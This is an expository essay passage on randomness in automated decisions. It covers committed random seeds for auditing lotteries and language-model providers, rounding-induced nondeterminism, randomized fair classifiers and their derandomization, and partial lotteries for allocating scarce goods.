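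Kroll and colleagues' main example is the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which grants 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. Its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could replay a draw, and programming errors led to incorrect results in the 2012 lottery. Some applicants suspect that the government favours certain people, which can expose winners to reprisals at home. The State Department can't publish the applications to show that the draw was fair, because they are private. Kroll and colleagues propose that it commit to the software and the applications, then draw the random seed by a method it can't control. It would then publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the data, that the committed software and data produce the announced result. It is harder to prove that none of the applicants were invented.

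New York City, by contrast, doesn't tell families how its school admissions lottery combines priority rules and random numbers to determine a child's chances, according to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026). Officials cite trade secrets and the risk that parents would game the system. Neither reason rules out a commitment, which would let the city prove later that it had applied one rule to everyone. Kroll and colleagues regard this as a minimum, and trace it to the principle in US due-process law that rules should be general and not designed for individual cases.

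Seeds also make checks of language models more powerful. A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from calculated probabilities. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lets a verifier rerun the model with the provider's seed. More than 98 percent of the tokens match exactly. After 300 tokens, the method can almost perfectly detect a provider who has secretly compressed the model's numbers to 4 bits. Tests without a shared seed can check only whether the outputs look statistically right, which leaves a dishonest provider many outputs to choose from.

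### Deterministic programs that give different answers

The tokens don't all match because computers round. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, and the order may depend on how many other requests the computer is handling. Removing the random draw therefore doesn't guarantee the same output every time. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model always picked the most probable token, yet gave 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs on the same input. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also finds such differences between runs, and warns that even a fixed seed may not prevent them.

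Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, looked for the same effect in 180 programs that sort texts into categories. Repeating a run under identical conditions gave bit-for-bit identical results. When they changed only how the computer carried out the calculation, a text's category changed only if its top two categories were nearly tied. Changing the amount of blank padding around a text had a larger effect, altering about 10 percent of the assigned categories, because in some programs it changed the position numbers of the real words.

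The traveller's slow and fast routes tie at the optimal price of time, so a rounding error may determine which one a program picks as cheaper. An operator who bans random draws but sets no rule for breaking such ties has a formally deterministic policy that is unpredictable in practice. A declared tie-breaking rule fixes this if the program treats nearly equal values as equal.

Exact replay also requires records of the software and hardware. In a test for *EigenAI* (2026), two machines with the same type of chip produced identical outputs in all 10,000 runs with recorded seeds, but a different type of chip gave slightly different scores. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that demand for deterministic operation is growing and that vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models, have recently adopted a method for it.

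### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári accepts that carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers can help with reproducibility, but says that accountability and explainability remain problems. Committed seeds partly address these problems by letting an operator prove that it followed its own procedure, but they don't explain the result to a customer. The operator can show that the customer's number was 0.17 and the cutoff was 2/7, but it has no reason for treating this customer differently from another with the same data.

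A deterministic rule doesn't always provide a reason either. The traveller who takes the slow route whenever the temperature is below 0.6 degrees follows a fixed rule, but the temperature has nothing to do with the trip. A lender who accepted applicants according to the last digits of their application numbers would also be following a fixed rule based on something irrelevant to the loan.

A classifier decides yes or no for each person, and demographic parity, a common fairness constraint, requires equal acceptance rates across groups. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2024) gives an example where every deterministic classifier that satisfies parity is wrong half the time, while a randomized one is wrong 3/8 of the time.

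The same numbers arise with two equally large groups. Members of the first all look alike to the classifier, and half are qualified. In the second, half the members have high scores and half have low scores, and 3/4 of the high scorers and 1/4 of the low scorers are qualified. A deterministic classifier has to accept all of the first group or none of it, so parity forces it to do the same with the second, and it is wrong about half of the people overall. A randomized classifier can accept the high scorers in the second group and toss a fair coin for each member of the first. It is wrong about 1/2 of the first group and 1/4 of the second, or 3/8 overall.

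The coin flip is necessary here because many people have identical data. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) finds the same for a broad class of performance measures. A fixed cutoff can be optimal when scores vary continuously, but if many people share a score, the best classifier may have to randomize at the cutoff. Randomizing is also unnecessary in atomless decision problems, because no single value of the data has positive probability.

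Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, give two objections to using a randomized classifier. The same person may get different answers on different days, and someone who should be rejected will eventually be accepted if they keep trying. They compare two ways of replacing a randomized classifier with a deterministic one. Let f(x) be the probability of accepting a person with data x. One method, which Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan published in 2019, uses a hash function to scramble each person's data into a threshold between 0 and 1, and accepts the person if f(x) is at least that threshold. The other draws one threshold for everybody.

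Suppose two similar applicants have acceptance probabilities of 0.50 and 0.52. With personal thresholds, they get different decisions half the time. With one common threshold, they get different decisions only when the threshold falls between 0.50 and 0.52, which happens 2% of the time. But if a thousand applicants all have an acceptance probability of 0.5, personal thresholds accept about 500 of them, while a common threshold accepts all or none. The tradeoff resembles the one between flipping a coin at every visit and drawing once at the start. Wu and colleagues therefore propose a third method, which usually gives similar people the same threshold and dissimilar people different ones. It keeps the overall acceptance rate close to the original with a modest loss of consistency.

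Other conversions accept some loss of accuracy or fairness. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) fixes the learned multipliers and then finds the best deterministic classifier for them, which may break the fairness constraint slightly. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) first fixes the label of common inputs where one label is clearly better, then divides the remaining inputs into cells and makes one random choice per cell. With high probability, the extra error in every group is below a bound that shrinks towards zero as the number of samples used for the conversion grows.

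### When people want chance

In some decisions, randomness is an advantage in itself rather than a drawback accepted for more reward. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on the philosopher John Broome's view that people can have claims to a good even when there isn't enough for everyone. If one kidney is available and two patients have survival chances of 51 and 49 percent, always choosing the first patient ignores the second's nearly equal claim. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims gives both a chance.

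Brad Hooker, another philosopher, objects that such a lottery can be very unfair when the claims are far apart, such as survival chances of 99 and 1 percent. Jain and colleagues respond by giving part of the supply to the strongest claims and holding a lottery only among people near the cutoff. They tested this on Swiss data, selecting the quarter of unemployed people most likely to stay out of work for at least a year. Allocating half of the places by lottery near the cutoff lowered the share of correct choices by only 0.8 percentage points. Predictions near a cutoff are uncertain, so a strict ranking there is less meaningful than it looks.

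Jain and colleagues also worry that if many employers use the same ranking, the same people can be shut out everywhere. In one simulation with more than two decision-makers, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by more than 20 percent under a partial lottery, while expected utility fell by 2 percent. They don't extend the argument to criminal justice, where a court has to judge each defendant separately and not in competition with others.

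*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) proposes a rule that is easier to explain. A candidate's chance of selection rises linearly with estimated quality, within the limits of 0 and 1. A small change in one review can therefore change that chance only slightly, whereas under a strict cutoff it could decide the outcome.

Randomizing also helps against people who adapt to the rules. *Patrol Security Game* (2024) finds that a more random patrol schedule can help the defender when attackers face a high penalty if caught. Chen, Li and Yin (2022), in *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, design policies that complete a task with certainty while making the system as unpredictable as possible. Letting attackers foresee the patrols would defeat the purpose of randomizing, but an auditor can still use a committed seed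 to check the patrols afterwards.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) shows that randomizing can even improve accuracy when people can change their data. Suppose half the people are qualified and have a score of 2, and the rest have a score of 1. If raising a score from 1 to 2 costs half of what acceptance is worth, everyone with a 1 will raise it if the rule accepts only 2s. Every deterministic rule is then right half the time. A rule that always accepts people with a 2 and accepts people with a 1 half the time removes the incentive to cheat, and is right 3/4 of the time.

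These arguments don't automatically support the randomized optimum of a constrained problem. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (2021) observes that randomization is a consequence of planning with several objectives, not itself an objective. A patrol that randomizes in one state may remain predictable in every other state. The action probabilities also depend on the budget rather than on anyone's claim.

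In the example of the repair worker with three sites, sites 2 and 3 offer the same reward at the same cost, but the sparingly randomized optimal policy accepts calls from site 2 with probability 3/4 and never accepts calls from site 3. Accepting calls from each with probability 3/8 earns the same reward and treats the two sites equally, but the auditor then has to check two probabilities instead of one. A designer who wants equal treatment has to add it as a constraint, because a solver that returns a vertex will otherwise produce a policy that favours one of the two sites.
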